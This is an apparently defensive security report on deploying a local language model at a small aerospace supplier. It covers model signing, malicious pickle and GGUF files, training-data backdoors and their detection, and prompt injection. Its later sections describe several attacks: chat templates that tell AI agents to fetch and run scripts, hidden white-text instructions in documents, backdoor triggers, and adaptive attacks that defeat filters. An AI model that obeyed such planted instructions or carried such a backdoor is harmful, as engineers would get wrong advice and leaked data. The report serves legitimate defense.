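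By default, Ollama accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, and the operator has to change one setting to let other machines in. The supplier would have to make the same kind of change to run its web page and its model on separate servers. If nobody then wrote the firewall rules, any machine that could reach the server could use the model.

The total of 175,108 overstates how many hosts were open at any one time. About 36% of the hosts appeared in only one observation. About 23,000 hosts, or 13%, appeared more than 100 times each and accounted for nearly 76% of all observations.

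More than 48% of the hosts advertised tool calling, which lets a model trigger functions in other software. A stranger who finds such a host may be able to trigger those functions as well as get free answers. SentinelOne considers the combination of tools, weak authentication and an open connection the most severe risk it found.

The scan has limits as evidence about a company like the supplier. SentinelOne gives no figure for hosts without a login. It describes the persistent group as usable without authentication in one passage and as "often lacking" it in another. It also doesn't report how many hosts attackers used. Many of the operators were probably hobbyists, since 56% of the hosts were on fixed-line telecom networks, a category that includes home internet providers.

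In May 2026, the security firm Cyera disclosed a flaw that made open Ollama servers much more dangerous. According to the technology writer NewMaxx (2026), anyone who could connect to a vulnerable server could read parts of its memory with three requests and no login. The memory could contain the operator's instructions, other users' conversations and secret keys for other services. Cyera estimated that about 300,000 Ollama servers were exposed at the time. This estimate can't be compared directly with SentinelOne's count, which added up hosts over many months.

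Ollama had released a fix on 25 February, more than two months before the disclosure. It did not flag the fix as a security update in the release notes, so many operators did not know they needed it. On the supplier's network, the allow list would have blocked the three requests from an engineer's infected laptop, so an attacker would have had to take over the web page's server or the administrator's workstation first.

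### Patching drivers and firmware

The agencies advise deployers to follow notices from the makers of their GPUs, processors and memory, and to install updates, such as new drivers or firmware (software stored on the hardware itself).

Security updates are frequent. NVIDIA published driver security bulletins in October 2025, January 2026 and May 2026, according to GamingOnLinux's *NVIDIA reveal more GPU driver security flaws for May 2026* (2026). The May updates fixed 14 flaws, the worst with a severity score of 8.8, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack*. NVIDIA also fixed flaws in Triton Inference Server and TensorRT-LLM, two of its programs for running models, according to OSG's *HIGH NVIDIA GPU Display Drivers Multiple Vulnerabilities* (2026), an advisory for research computing centres.

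To update a driver, the supplier has to stop the assistant, replace the driver, usually restart the machine, and load the weights again. Loading 140 gigabytes at two gigabytes per second takes 70 seconds, so the whole job might fit into an evening. A driver that does not work with the inference software is more disruptive, because with only one server the engineers have no assistant until the administrator restores the old version. Firmware updates need more caution because a bad one can be harder to reverse.

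A recent change to NVIDIA's toolkit shows why an administrator might hesitate. In February 2025, NVIDIA fixed an earlier vulnerability by changing the default so that containers no longer automatically loaded their own copies of certain compatibility libraries, which help newer GPU programs run on older drivers. NVIDIA explains the change in the vulnerability record at GCVE (2025). In its *Release Notes Archive* (2025), AWS told customers to adjust their settings to keep their containers working with several versions of NVIDIA's software.

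NVIDIA restored the feature in version 1.17.5 by adding a new helper, which operators later had to switch off because of the flaw Wiz found. Version 1.17.7 then caused failures in some installations, and NVIDIA recommended that affected users stay on 1.17.6, which was also vulnerable. The release notes for 1.17.8 describe a bugfix release and do not mention CVE-2025-23266, so an administrator who read only those notes had no reason to treat the update as urgent.

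Other software makers can add delays to driver updates. *January 2026* (2026), a notice from the engineering design software maker Dassault Systèmes, announced on 10 February that the company had certified NVIDIA's January driver for its workstations. A deployer that waits for this certification runs the old driver in the meantime.

Some organizations accept the disruption. EGI's *NVIDIA Container Toolkit vulnerability* (2025) gave European research computing sites one week to install the July 2025 fix, apply a workaround or remove the toolkit. Sites that did none of these risked suspension.

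Another toolkit flaw followed in July 2026. It has a severity score of 8.5 and affects all versions up to 1.19.0, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026). This time there was no easy workaround. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* lists the corrected version, 1.19.1, but no alternative that meets the company's standards for ease of use.

The agencies prefer to receive vendor notices through the Common Security Advisory Framework, a standard format that software can compare with a company's list of its machines. NVIDIA publishes bulletins in that format, according to Wiz's *CVE-2026-24260*. The format saves a lot of reading in a data centre with many kinds of hardware. A company with one AI server can manage with an email subscription and a record of its installed versions.

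Automatic updates would save the administrator more work, but attackers can exploit the updater itself. NewMaxx also describes flaws in Ollama's updater for Windows, which did not really check the digital signatures on new versions and could let an attacker install malicious code that stayed on the machine.

### What a small deployer can manage

Most of the controls on the engineer's route are cheap. Security keys cost a few tens of dollars each, and a privileged workstation is a second laptop. A business firewall can usually create a segment and enforce five rules. TLS and role-based access are standard features of the software the supplier probably already uses.

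Some of these measures are also official priorities. *Brilliant at the Basics*, published by the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense), lists ten practices for defense suppliers, especially small and mid-sized ones. It puts phishing-resistant MFA first and advises firms to move away from MFA by text message or push notification. In September 2026 the NSA (2026) issued its own guide to basic security, which ranks measures by effectiveness, although its announcement gives no measurements. The most urgent tier includes a network inventory, phishing-resistant MFA and patching, according to WaterISAC's *NSA Releases Best Practices Guide for Cyber Hygiene to Counter AI-Enhanced Targeting* (2026). Segmentation and other zero trust practices come later.

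Segmentation should come sooner for a new AI server. Dividing up an existing company network can take months, because old machines often depend on connections that nobody has written down. A new server has no such connections, so it can start in its own segment on the first day.

Attribute-based access is harder for a small company because it needs personnel and device records that are kept correct every day. The supplier could start with one role for each aircraft program and check each month who holds it. Setting up a virtual machine with direct access to the GPUs takes specialist knowledge, but the setup needs much less attention afterwards.

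Patching requires skilled people for as long as the server runs. The Department of War places it sixth and tells suppliers to rank flaws by how easily an attacker could exploit them in the supplier's own systems, rather than by a generic severity score. On that basis, the Ollama memory leak would be urgent on any server that many machines can reach. The toolkit flaw has almost the same severity score but could probably wait until the weekend at a company that builds all its own containers.

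Someone has to read each advisory and know the server well enough to make that judgment, and a small manufacturer may not employ such a person. It can hire an IT contractor, but the contractor will need administrator access to the server and should have to use a security key and a dedicated workstation, as an employee would.

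## Checking a model before it runs and after every change

The NSA and its partners warn deployers not to run a newly acquired model "right away in the enterprise environment". Their advice on what to do first is spread over several headings. In working order, the deployer should check where the model came from, verify its hash and signature, inspect and scan it in a separate zone, test it, store it under version control and release it. The deployer should also keep the previous version ready in case the new one fails.

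For the first model, the separate zone can be the new server itself, before anyone connects it to the company network or copies confidential documents onto it. Later versions are harder to test because the assistant is already using the graphics processors. The supplier needs a second set of processors or has to test in the evening while the assistant is off.

### Who published the file

In May 2026 a fake OpenAI model reached the top of the trending list on Hugging Face, the largest public hub for AI models. The attacker had copied the description of a real OpenAI release into a repository (a published folder of files) called "Open-OSS/privacy-filter". It had about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes within 18 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026), but somebody probably inflated these figures to make the repository look trustworthy.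 Six more repositories, some named after popular models such as DeepSeek and Qwen, contained a script similar to the one in the fake OpenAI repository.

The harm came from loader.py, a script that users were instructed to run. On Windows machines, it fetched a program that stole browser data and cryptocurrency wallets, according to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). A scanner that checked only the weights would have missed the script.

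The supplier should therefore start at the developer's own website, follow its link to the hub and write down the exact account name. Download counts are not evidence of who published a model. The supplier should download the weights and configuration files, but not any scripts.

### What a matching hash proves

Suppose the developer's page lists a SHA-256 hash for each file, and the hashes of the supplier's copies match. SHA-256 produces a 256-bit value, so the chance that a damaged file has the right hash is about 1 in 2^256, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with a given hash. The supplier can therefore be confident that it has the same bytes as whoever computed the published hashes.

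A matching hash does not show who published the model. An attacker who takes over the developer's account can replace both the model and the hash beside it, and the check will still pass. A hash is much better evidence when it is published separately from the model, for instance in an announcement on the developer's own site.

A digital signature solves much of this problem. The publisher signs the hashes with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An attacker who controls the hub account but not the private key can't sign an altered model.

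The supplier still has to know whose signature to expect. The creator of the fake OpenAI repository could have signed every file with their own key, and each signature would have been valid. A real developer can also unknowingly sign a harmful model if somebody poisoned its training data. Together, the hash and the signature show that the file is unchanged and identify who vouches for it, but neither shows that the model is safe.

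### Current signing standards

The best-supported open standard seems to be OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the software in April, and the specification followed in June. OpenSSF (2025) credits contributors from Google, NVIDIA, Meta, Microsoft and several other companies.

The software hashes every file in the model's folder and lists the paths and hashes in a manifest, according to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*. The publisher signs the manifest, so one signature can cover the weights and the configuration files. OpenSSF lets publishers use an ordinary key pair, a certificate they issue themselves, or Sigstore, a service that ties signatures to a login identity. With Sigstore, the person checking a model names the identity they expect and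 the login provider that confirms it, according to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*.

Adoption is incomplete. HiddenLayer, which helped develop the software, says NVIDIA's NGC catalog and Google's Kaggle are "actively adopting" the standard. The package page for Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) still labels the software "alpha", meaning an early version. Sharif points out in a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force that Sigstore's signatures do not cover where the training data came from or what the model later answers.

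The supplier's model may well be unsigned. If so, the supplier can record the hashes when it first downloads the model, compare them with any the developer has published elsewhere, and sign its own copy. Even if the developer signed the model, the supplier needs its own signature after fine-tuning, because the developer's signature won't match the changed weights.

### A loose phrase about encryption

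The agencies recommend using signatures and checksums to confirm a file's origin and integrity, but their example is misleading. They suggest that deployers "encrypt safetensors to protect their integrity and confidentiality". Encrypting a file in safetensors, a format for model weights, keeps it confidential but protects its integrity only if the encryption is authenticated.

A common method called counter mode shows the problem. The software uses the key to generate a long string of secret bits, K, and combines it with the file, P, by an operation called exclusive-or, written ⊕. This flips a bit of the file wherever K has a 1. The encrypted file is

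C = P ⊕ K

An intruder who can write to the archive, but has no key, flips some bits of the encrypted file. If D marks the flipped positions, the file is now C ⊕ D, and decryption gives

(C ⊕ D) ⊕ K = P ⊕ D

The same bits have flipped in the weights, and the software reports no error. One bit of each weight holds its sign, so the intruder can turn 0.5 into −0.5 by flipping that bit. The intruder can easily find the right bit because the supplier's model has the same layout as the public model it started from.

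Authenticated encryption, such as AES-GCM, adds a short tag computed from the key and the encrypted file. If anyone has changed the file, the tag no longer matches and the software will not decrypt it. But anyone who can decrypt the file can also create a valid tag, so the tag does not show which key holder created it. The supplier should sign the model first, then encrypt it in an authenticated mode.

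### Model files that run code

Some model formats let a file run commands when it is loaded. The best known is pickle, Python's own format for saving objects. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a pickle file as a sequence of instructions for rebuilding an object. One instruction imports a function by name, and another calls it with arguments stored in the file. An ordinary model file calls functions that create arrays and fill them with weights, but a malicious one can call the function that passes commands to the operating system. The attacker's command then runs during loading, before anyone uses the model.

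A safetensors file contains a header that lists each array's name, number type, shape and position, followed by raw numbers. The loader copies the numbers into memory and runs no instructions from the file, so an attacker would need to find a bug in the loader itself.

Pickle remains common. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month. They found pickle-based files in 929 of them, or 9.3%, including repositories from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.

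In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs reported malicious models on Hugging Face. According to heise online's *Hugging Face*, the models opened a reverse shell, a connection through which an attacker can type commands on the victim's machine. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) analyzed another malicious model in May 2026. Loading its files ran shell commands, read sensitive files and connected to outside servers. Hugging Face had flagged the model as unsafe, but anyone could still download it.

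The supplier can avoid the problem by accepting only safetensors files, which most developers of large language models now provide. A company with older models may not have that choice. It can use a restricted loader, which lets a pickle file call only approved functions, but these loaders also reject some harmless models. Qin and colleagues cite a test in which one such loader, PickleBall, failed to load 51 of 252 harmless models.

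### How often scanners are wrong

The agencies tell deployers to use AI-specific scanners "if and when available". Several are now available for pickle files, and they disagree widely. Qin and colleagues tested three of them, along with their own scanner, DITTO, on 959 harmless and 92 malicious models:

| Scanner | Models it could scan | Harmless models flagged | Malicious models missed |
|---|---|---|---|
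| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |

The error rates leave out models that a scanner could not process, which makes the scanners look more accurate than they are, especially ModelScan. An attacker can exploit such failures. All three older scanners failed to process seven malicious files because of how the attacker had packaged them, though AI software would have loaded the files. A company should treat a model as having failed the check if its scan does not finish.

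Fickling flags almost everything because it permits very few functions. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, also relies largely on the names of the functions a file imports, but harmless models and attacks sometimes import the same ones. DITTO traces what the file would do with each function, without running the dangerous steps, and uses a language model to assess whether the behavior looks normal.

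DITTO's developers produced its figures using a benchmark they assembled. The figures also depend on which language model DITTO uses. When Qin and colleagues substituted GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious models, while a version with Gemini made no mistakes.

When malicious files are rare, even a low rate of false alarms creates extra work. Suppose one pickle model in 1,000 is malicious and a company scans 10,000. At the measured rates, DITTO would find all 10 malicious models and flag about 70 harmless ones, so seven out of eight warnings would be false. PickleScan would flag nearly 2,900 harmless models. Staff who see that many false warnings will probably start to ignore warnings altogether.

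### Malware behind the weights and in the template

In November 2026 the security researcher Düzgün reported on a scan of 3.27 million public Hugging Face repositories. He found five malicious ones, which users had downloaded 2,428 times, according to the Russian article *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026). The count is tiny, but it includes only the kinds of attack that the scan looked for.

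All five used GGUF, a popular format for running models on personal computers. GGUF files hold data rather than instructions, so loading one does not run code, as loading a pickle file can. In two of the five, the attacker had added a Windows program after the end of the weights, in a part of the file that the software running the model never reads. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time* notes that a GGUF file can also contain a chat template, which determines how the software arranges a conversation before passing it to the model. In the same two models, the attacker changed the template so that every answer began with a command that would extract and start the hidden program if the user ran it. The program could steal passwords, record keystrokes and take pictures with the webcam.

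The other three repositories contained no such program. Their hidden instructions were meant to make AI agents with command-line access download and run a script.

On 14 and 16 November, the attacker uploaded the two models used to deliver the Windows program, then changed their templates on 26 November. According to GIGAZINE's *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告* (2026), the program was present from the first upload, but nothing yet started it. 黃 (2026), in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, a report for the Hong Kong outlet HK01, describes the first files as clean. On either account, someone who read the templates on 20 November would have found nothing wrong.

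Safetensors files do not allow extra data at the end, but 黃 warns that they rely on separate configuration files, where an attacker can alter the template just as easily. The supplier should read the template, which is usually short enough to read in one sitting. It should also download a fixed version of the model, so that the publisher's later changes do not reach the server unchecked.

### Backdoors learned in training

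A backdoored model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in its input. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a model that correctly names the capital of Peru even when the user suggests a wrong answer, but agrees with the user if the question starts with "Quartz ledger:". In the supplier's case, the trigger might be a part number that makes the model recommend the wrong coating.

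A code scanner can't find a backdoor in a model's weights because the weights contain no code. A backdoored model can have arrays with the same names and shapes as a clean model's and differ only in their values, and nobody can tell what a single weight does by looking at it. Ordinary testing is also unlikely to find the backdoor, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion possible three-token triggers.

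In October 2025, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities showed that a backdoor needs little poisoned data. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), they trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and several hundred random tokens. The aim was to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

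The attack worked with 250 poisoned documents at every model size, but not with 100. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison. But training on over 20 times more clean data than the smallest models did not protect the largest ones.

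The experiment has limits for a company choosing a 70-billion-parameter model, because the largest model tested was less than a fifth of that size. Gibberish is also easy to notice, and a backdoor that gives subtly wrong advice may need more examples. In a related test with a different backdoor, further training on clean data slowly weakened the effect.

### A catalog of data sources

The agencies advise deployers to keep a catalog of trusted data sources and, for models trained by others, to examine the developer's list "when available". Deployers can use such a list to spot an obviously bad source, but not to rule out 250 planted pages in a large collection from the public web.

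The catalog is more useful for fine-tuning, where the supplier chooses every document. The catalog could record each document's hash, author and date, and who approved it. Souly and colleagues found that in fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data, so the supplier can't count on thousands of genuine reports to dilute a few hundred false ones. A sensible precaution would be to review any large batch of documents from one person or folder before using it.

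### The best detection results so far

Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner has the strongest published record among methods that run the suspect model. Models tend to memorize the examples that poisoned them, so the scanner extracts memorized text, looks for recurring phrases and checks how each affects the model's answers and internal attention. It detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Those tests covered backdoors with a fixed output in models of up to 14 billion parameters. The scanner may miss triggers that vary or depend on context.

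Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested the scanner on a backdoor of their own and found only weak evidence of memorization. They instead train a second model, assumed to be clean, to imitate the suspect model's internal calculations on ordinary prompts. The second model learns the suspect's normal behavior but not its response to the trigger, so the two diverge on prompts close to the trigger.

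The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts by how far the models diverged, and scored the ranking from 0 to 1, where 1 means the prompts most closely related to the backdoor come first. One version of the method scored 0.78 on a backdoor about Harry Potter, compared with 0.18 for a random order. On a copy of a well-known "sleeper agent" model, it scored only 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order. The researchers had deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some, so a company with a narrower set of prompts might see no signal.

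Khilar's method checks a fine-tuned model for backdoors without running it. It compares the suspect model's weights with those of the trusted original and several clean fine-tuned versions, then looks for a token to which the suspect has become unusually sensitive. It identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. Khilar also devised two attacks that defeat the method. In the more worrying one, the attacker trains the model to keep the measured sensitivity low without making the backdoor less effective.

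The models in that experiment had at most about half a billion parameters. The method also requires an original model that the auditor trusts. The supplier could use the method to look for poisoning in its own fine-tuning, but it has no trusted original to compare with the model it downloaded.

Inspection also has theoretical limits. Khilar cites proofs that, for some kinds of neural network and under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker who constructs the weights directly can hide a backdoor from any efficient inspection. The proofs leave open whether an attacker who can only poison the training data could do the same.

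No detection result described here covers a model as large as the supplier's. The choice of developer therefore matters more than any scan, and engineers should check the assistant's advice against the official specification before acting on it.

### Adversarial tests and outside audits

The supplier should begin with ordinary tests, such as 300 varied questions whose answers its engineers know. If the assistant makes no serious errors, the supplier can be about 95% confident that the rate of serious errors on similar questions is below 1%. This calculation does not apply to attackers, who look for unusual questions that make the assistant fail.

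The agencies therefore recommend adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. At the supplier, they could try to draw out confidential test results, obtain one aircraft program's data through the other's model, or plant instructions in a document that the assistant reads. The agencies also advise deployers to hire outside experts to audit the system and try to break into it (penetration testing) before launch.

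In support of that advice, the guidance cites a paper that is skeptical about much of this work, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024). Feffer, Sinha and colleagues studied six public exercises, including tests of GPT-4 and Claude, and surveyed 104 research papers. They found no agreement on what red teaming means, who should do it or how to report the results. Testers with little time returned to problems that were easy to trigger and left harder ones alone. All six exercises found problematic behavior, but none led to a decision to withhold the model. The researchers conclude that treating red teaming as a cure for every risk "verges on security theater".

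The paper's criticism applies mainly to tests of how the model behaves, and the agencies don't address it. The paper says little about penetration tests of servers, which are an older and better-defined practice. It also doesn't argue against testing, since red teams in all six exercises found harmful behavior that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

Feffer and colleagues also explain why using an outside team only partly solves the problem. Internal testers may never recommend stopping a release because their employer wants to launch. Outside testers are freer to recommend it but usually can't enforce their recommendation.

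The supplier can address some of this in the testing contract, using questions from Feffer and colleagues' checklist. The contract should identify the exact version under test, preferably by its hash, and the attacker the testers should imitate. It should give the testers the access and time such an attacker might have, and require them to list what they did not test. Most importantly, the supplier should decide beforehand which findings would stop the launch, and give the security chief the authority to stop it.

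### What counts as a change

An audit describes the version that the auditors saw. The agencies tell deployers to run a full evaluation before they switch to a new version of the model, and to test thoroughly after any modification. They leave the "acceptable limits" to the deployer, who should set them before seeing the results. Smaller changes can matter as well:

| Change | Possible problem | Check |
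|---|---|---|
| New version from the developer | New backdoor or weaker resistance to misuse | The whole sequence, starting with the source |
| New fine-tuning | Poisoned documents, or worse answers on old subjects | Review of added documents; all tests |
| Compressed weights, to save memory | Different answers | All tests |
| New chat template or standing instructions | Hidden or conflicting instructions | Line-by-line comparison; security tests |
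| Update to the inference server | Changed settings or output | Vendor's notes; a sample of tests |

The supplier should keep its old test questions and add one for every failure it finds. It should also keep some questions out of the fine-tuning documents, or the model may pass by repeating memorized answers.

### Version control and going back

The agencies want deployers to store code, models, settings, data and tests in a version control system, which records every change and who made it. Ordinary version control systems handle a 140-gigabyte file of weights badly, so the supplier can put the weights in its archive and keep a small release record under version control. The record would contain the hashes of the weights and template, the list of fine-tuning documents, the server's version and settings, the test results and the name of the person who approved the release.

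The same record helps detect tampering, which the agencies recommend scanning for continuously. The supplier could recompute the hashes of the server's files every night and compare them with the record. Reading the weights takes about a minute. The record must be kept on another machine, or an intruder who replaces the weights could also replace the expected hash.

A new version should go first to a few engineers while the old one remains available. If it fails, the administrator restores the old weights together with their template and settings, since a mismatched template can make a good model give bad answers. The agencies suggest preparing automated rollbacks, with a person involved as a safeguard. Automation suits obvious failures, such as a server that won't start, but a person should decide whether to roll back if someone complains that the new version gives worse advice about coatings.

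The agencies describe the goal as a return to the "last known good state", which can be hard to identify after poisoning. If the supplier discovers in September that somebody planted false test reports among the fine-tuning documents in March, every version trained on those reports is suspect, even if it passed all its tests. The supplier has to search its release records for the last version trained without them, so it needs to keep more than one old version. It should also avoid restoring an old inference server with the old model, because that could bring back security flaws that later updates fixed.

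## Securing the interface and filtering what reaches the model

For AI systems that expose an API, the NSA and its partners recommend that deployers authenticate and authorize every caller over an encrypted connection. They also recommend validating and sanitizing all input to reduce the risk of attacks such as prompt injection, in which text makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. Well-tested methods exist for controlling API access, but nobody has found a reliable way to sanitize text for a language model.

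### Callers and their rights

The supplier's engineers log in to a web page with security keys, but the web server sends their requests to the inference server. A program can't press the button on a security key, so it needs a credential of its own. The supplier could give the web server a certificate and set the inference server to refuse any connection without one, so that both ends of the TLS connection prove their identity. A secret API key is easier to set up, but anyone who finds it in a settings file can use it.

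The system also has to identify the engineer asking each question. This matters most for document search, the part of the assistant that finds relevant passages in company files and adds them to the question. If the search uses one account that can open every folder, an engineer can read another aircraft program's test reports by asking about them. The web server should pass on proof of the engineer's identity, such as a short-lived token signed by the login system, and the search should cover only the folders that engineer may open.

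The agencies attach four codes to this recommendation, covering unique credentials, removal of departing employees' credentials, detection of failed login attempts, and phishing-resistant MFA. The first two apply equally to programs and people. For example, an engineer may create an API key for a test script, and if nobody records it, the key will keep working after she leaves.

### Sanitizing input to a database

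The supplier can apply exact rules to input, such as limiting the length of a question, accepting only certain file types, and stripping out invisible characters, which a model can read but a person can't see. These checks catch malformed input and stop one user from tying up the graphics processors, but they don't catch a harmful instruction in ordinary English.

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an attack on databases that use the query language SQL. Suppose the supplier has an older web page where engineers type a part number to find its test reports. A carelessly written program pastes whatever they type between quotation marks in a database command. An attacker can type a quotation mark, which ends the part number early, followed by their own command, and the database will run it.

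Sanitizing can work here because SQL has a fixed grammar, so a programmer can find out which characters end a piece of data and neutralize them. A parameterized query is safer. The program first sends the database a command with a blank in it, and the database interprets that command before receiving the part number. It then only compares the part number with the numbers on file, so nothing an attacker types can become a command.

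In March 2024, CISA and the FBI urged software makers to use parameterized queries and called input sanitization "brittle, difficult to enforce at scale". A month later, both agencies co-signed guidance that recommends sanitization against prompt injection without mentioning this weakness. They may have had little choice, since language models have no equivalent of the parameterized query.

### One stream of text

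David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's NCSC, explained the difference in a December 2025 post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A language model does not distinguish between data and instructions. It only predicts the next token from the text so far.

The supplier's inference server receives the standing instructions, the question and the document passages as one sequence of tokens. The chat template puts markers between them, and developers train models to give some parts priority over others. But nothing in the computation enforces either the separation or the priority, so a cleverly worded passage can have the same effect as an instruction from the operator.

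David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is. He describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that can be tricked into using its privileges for somebody who lacks them. Programmers can usually repair an ordinary confused deputy, but in his view deployers of language models can only reduce the likelihood of prompt injection and the damage it does. He is especially wary of filters that block known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

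### Injection by a user and through a document

In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instruction. A spy with an engineer's password could tell the assistant to ignore its standing instructions and recite confidential test results. Authentication helps because it limits the possible attackers to people with a working login and links each question in the log to a named user.

In indirect injection, the attacker never logs in. Suppose a subcontractor's test report contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, for any AI system to recommend a certain coating and leave out a failed test. Months later, an engineer asks which coating suits a part that will sit in salt water. The search program finds the report because it is about that part, and adds its text to the question, including the hidden instruction. The model may then recommend the wrong coating. The engineer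 was authorized to ask, the connection was encrypted, and the search opened only permitted folders. The API controls check who sent the request, but not who wrote each passage in it.

The engineer may not notice a successful attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which an attack usually had to make the model do something harmful and keep any sign of it out of the final answer. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Real attackers seldom have this information, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind.

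### Twelve defenses against attackers who adapt

Many published defenses look excellent when their inventors test them on a fixed list of old attacks. In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested 12 defenses against attackers who could change their approach. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, broke most of them more than 90% of the time, although the majority had originally reported success rates near zero for attackers. Some of the 12 were meant to stop jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden answers. The results for prompt injection include these:

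| Defense | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the document | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to resist planted instructions | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate model flags suspicious text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | A separate model flags suspicious text | 71% |
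| MELON | Runs the task twice and compares the actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

The automated attacks worked by trial and error. A program proposed a text, ran it against the defended model, scored the result and used the score to write better versions. In some experiments a language model made the revisions, and in others the researchers trained an attacking model by rewarding it for success. They also held a competition with more than 500 human participants. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded in every scenario.

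The filters failed partly because many successful attacks resembled routine office notices, and a filter strict enough to block them would also block many harmless documents. Earlier tests had hidden the problem because they used a fixed set of attacks. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching let through as few as 1% of those attacks, but adaptive attacks later succeeded more than 95% of the time on the same benchmark.

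Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, when testing filters, gave the automated search the filter's rating of how suspicious each text was. Somebody who plants a report in the supplier's files gets no such feedback. But the supplier's model began as a public download, and its filter may be public too. An attacker can download whatever is public and practice on it without leaving a trace in the supplier's logs. Fine-tuning changes the model somewhat, so a rehearsed attack might fail on the real system, but it would be unwise to rely on that.

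### Results on 2026 models

The best models have become much better at resisting prompt injection. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. Against Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, 0.2% of single attempts succeeded, as did 2.0% of attackers allowed 15 attempts. The figures for 15 attempts were 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* cites Anthropic's own system card, which reports that Opus 5 also resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios.

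A stronger attacker can change the picture. For a Google DeepMind report in November 2026, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, set 16 AI agents to work on each attack. The agents shared notes and had 320 attempts between them. In each of 100 scenarios, they had to plant text that made the target model use a tool unrelated to the user's request. The most capable attacker produced these results:

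| Target model | Scenarios resisted for 150 attempts | Scenarios resisted for all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (open-weight) | 1% | 1% |

With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the attacker, Gemini 4 Argon resisted all 100 scenarios for 150 attempts. A model's score can therefore get worse as attackers get better AI, even if the model stays the same.

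The open-weight results matter most to the supplier, because it can't download Claude or Gemini. These results probably overstate the supplier's risk in one respect. Kurakin and colleagues wanted to measure whether a model follows planted instructions at all, so they deliberately chose harmless actions as the attacker's goals, and a model trained to recognize harm had none to detect. They also switched off Google's external defenses for the Gemini models. Still, the supplier has little reason to trust a model with a doctored report if it follows planted instructions in 99 out of 100 scenarios.

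*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of 41,824 attacks on 19 models, found that greater capability alone did not make a model robust. It also found that filters built for chat conversations worked poorly on instructions planted in documents and other surroundings, the kind the supplier would need to catch.

### Five hundred attempts against a 99% filter

A filter that stops 99% of attacks sounds strong until somebody attacks repeatedly. Suppose every attempt has a 1% chance of getting through, whatever happened to the others. The chance that 500 attempts all fail is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

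1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 99.3%

The attacker has a better than even chance after 69 attempts.

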